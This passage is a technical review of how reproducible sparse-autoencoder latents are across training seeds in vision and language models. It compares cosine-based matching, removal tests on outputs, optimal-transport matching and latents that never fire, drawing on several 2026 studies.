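Once the latents are paired, the code cosine alone predicts about as well as the cosine rule, and better on DINOv2. So how similarly two latents fire is at least as informative as the exact angle between their vectors. Directions still matter because the Hungarian algorithm used them to choose the pairs.

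A small layer error doesn't guarantee a small output error, because later layers can magnify a difference. Suppose the first latent contributes (1, 0) and its match contributes (1, 0.4), so the layer error is 0.16. If the next layer doubles the second entry, the difference grows to 0.8 and the error to 0.64. One pair at layer 11 of DINOv2 behaved like this on several sets of images, including a final set that wasn't used to select the pair. Its layer error on that final set was 0.18 and its output error was 0.45.

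The layer rule took an extra 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test. Li suggests screening pairs with the layer rule and testing the output only for removals whose final effect matters.

### Latents that pass with every other seed

A consensus dictionary needs latents that keep their effect across many seeds. Of the 640 sampled latents in each setting, this many passed with their matches in all four other SAEs:

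| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 50 | 211 | 368 |
| Expected if passes were independent | 0.1 | 19 | 153 |

The second row is calculated from the overall pass rates. Passes are concentrated in certain latents, and those that pass with all four seeds account for 66% to 82% of all passes. Some latents are reproducible in both direction and effect, while many others never are. This resembles the two peaks Gerasimov and colleagues found in reappearance rates.

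Ranking latents by cosine would find nearly the same set as the removal test. Li ranked each SAE's latents by their lowest decoder or encoder cosine with any of their four matches, then took as many from the top as had passed the removal test with all four. The two sets differed by at most three latents in any SAE. Comparing both vectors against several seeds may therefore be enough to build a consensus dictionary without the removal test.

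The latents that pass everywhere also tend to reconstruct more. On all five SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 and four of the five on SigLIP, they captured more variance than each of 200 random sets of the same size drawn from that SAE's sampled latents. At layer 11 of DINOv2, this was true of only one SAE, and on two others most of the random sets did at least as well. But, as in the GPT-2 masking experiment, the random sets don't closely match these latents in how often and how strongly they fire.

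### Other tests of matching

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) describe a latent by the activations on which it fires most strongly, each weighted by the latent's value, instead of by its decoder vector. The distance between two latents is the smallest total movement needed to shift one set of weights onto the other. For example, if latent A has half its weight at 0 and half at 1 on a line, and latent B has half at 0 and half at 3, the best plan moves half the weight two units, so the distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

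They used this to match latents across layers, where decoder vectors are harder to compare. A language model judged 59% of their matches between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2-2B similar, compared with 20% for matching by decoder cosine. They then substituted each match for the original latent in the SAE's reconstruction, but Gemma's next-token loss was almost the same either way (2.7478 and 2.7477). The overall loss depends on everything in the reconstruction, so a few bad matches barely change it. Li's output error avoids this problem because it divides by the effect of the removed latent.

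Cao and colleagues also tested matching within a single layer, using latents that respond to sums of two digits, such as one that might fire only when the first number is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match ranked the optimal-transport matches well above those based on decoder vectors. Optimal-transport matching could be applied directly to SAEs trained with different seeds, since they take the same activations as input.

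Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, objects that matching by decoder vectors nearly saturates when a dictionary has more latents than dimensions, because almost every latent then has a near neighbour and the score no longer separates good matches from poor ones. Yang therefore compares latents by their values on 50,000 tokens. The argument concerns checkpoints of a single run. It also applies more to average cosines than to counts at a threshold, since Lim and colleagues' rotation test produced no chance matches at a threshold of 0.7.

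Matching latents by their activations can make them look more alike than they are. Yang paired latents from different points in training by how similarly they fired, then tested whether paired latents were about equally specific to one part of speech. Even near the random start of training, the correlation in specificity was about 0.30, compared with 0.03 when each latent was paired with itself later in training. The pairs looked alike because the specificity score came from the same activations as the pairing. Li's main test largely avoids this circularity because it pairs latents by direction and compares their effects on the output.

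*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* accounts for chance agreement by comparing every stability score with random dictionaries, and also checks firing overlap and causal effects. A related post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, compares language models trained from different seeds, so both the models and their SAEs differ. It finds average best-match cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 on Pythia, but reports that the encoders fail severely despite these scores. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite an anonymous manuscript under review at the journal TMLR in 2026, "Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders", which, judging by its title, addresses the same problem.

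### Matches that never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that a latent can point in the right direction but never respond to the feature it seems to represent. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions, and the network represented only 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if a decoder vector had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction.

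In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained one, including some with a cosine of almost exactly 1. Removing a latent that never fires with its feature has no effect on that feature, though adding the latent's decoder vector can still steer the network.

One cause is that the network stored some features as opposite directions, f and −f. A latent that points along f has an absolute cosine of 1 with both, but its activation can't be negative, so it fires for only one. This affects measures that ignore sign, such as the one Song and colleagues use, but not the signed cosines in most seed studies. In badly trained TopK SAEs, a latent can also fail to fire because at least k other latents always have larger activations.

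Bal compares latents with known directions rather than with another seed, and the latents in question don't fire for their feature at all, so the results don't show that latents recur across seeds without affecting the output. Li's samples contained no silent latents, and removing any sampled latent changed the output measurably. But the smallest change that Li accepted was tiny, and the output error is relative, so two latents that barely affect the model can still pass. Comparing the absolute size of the changes for pairs that pass and pairs that fail would show whether the reproducible latents also affect the output most.
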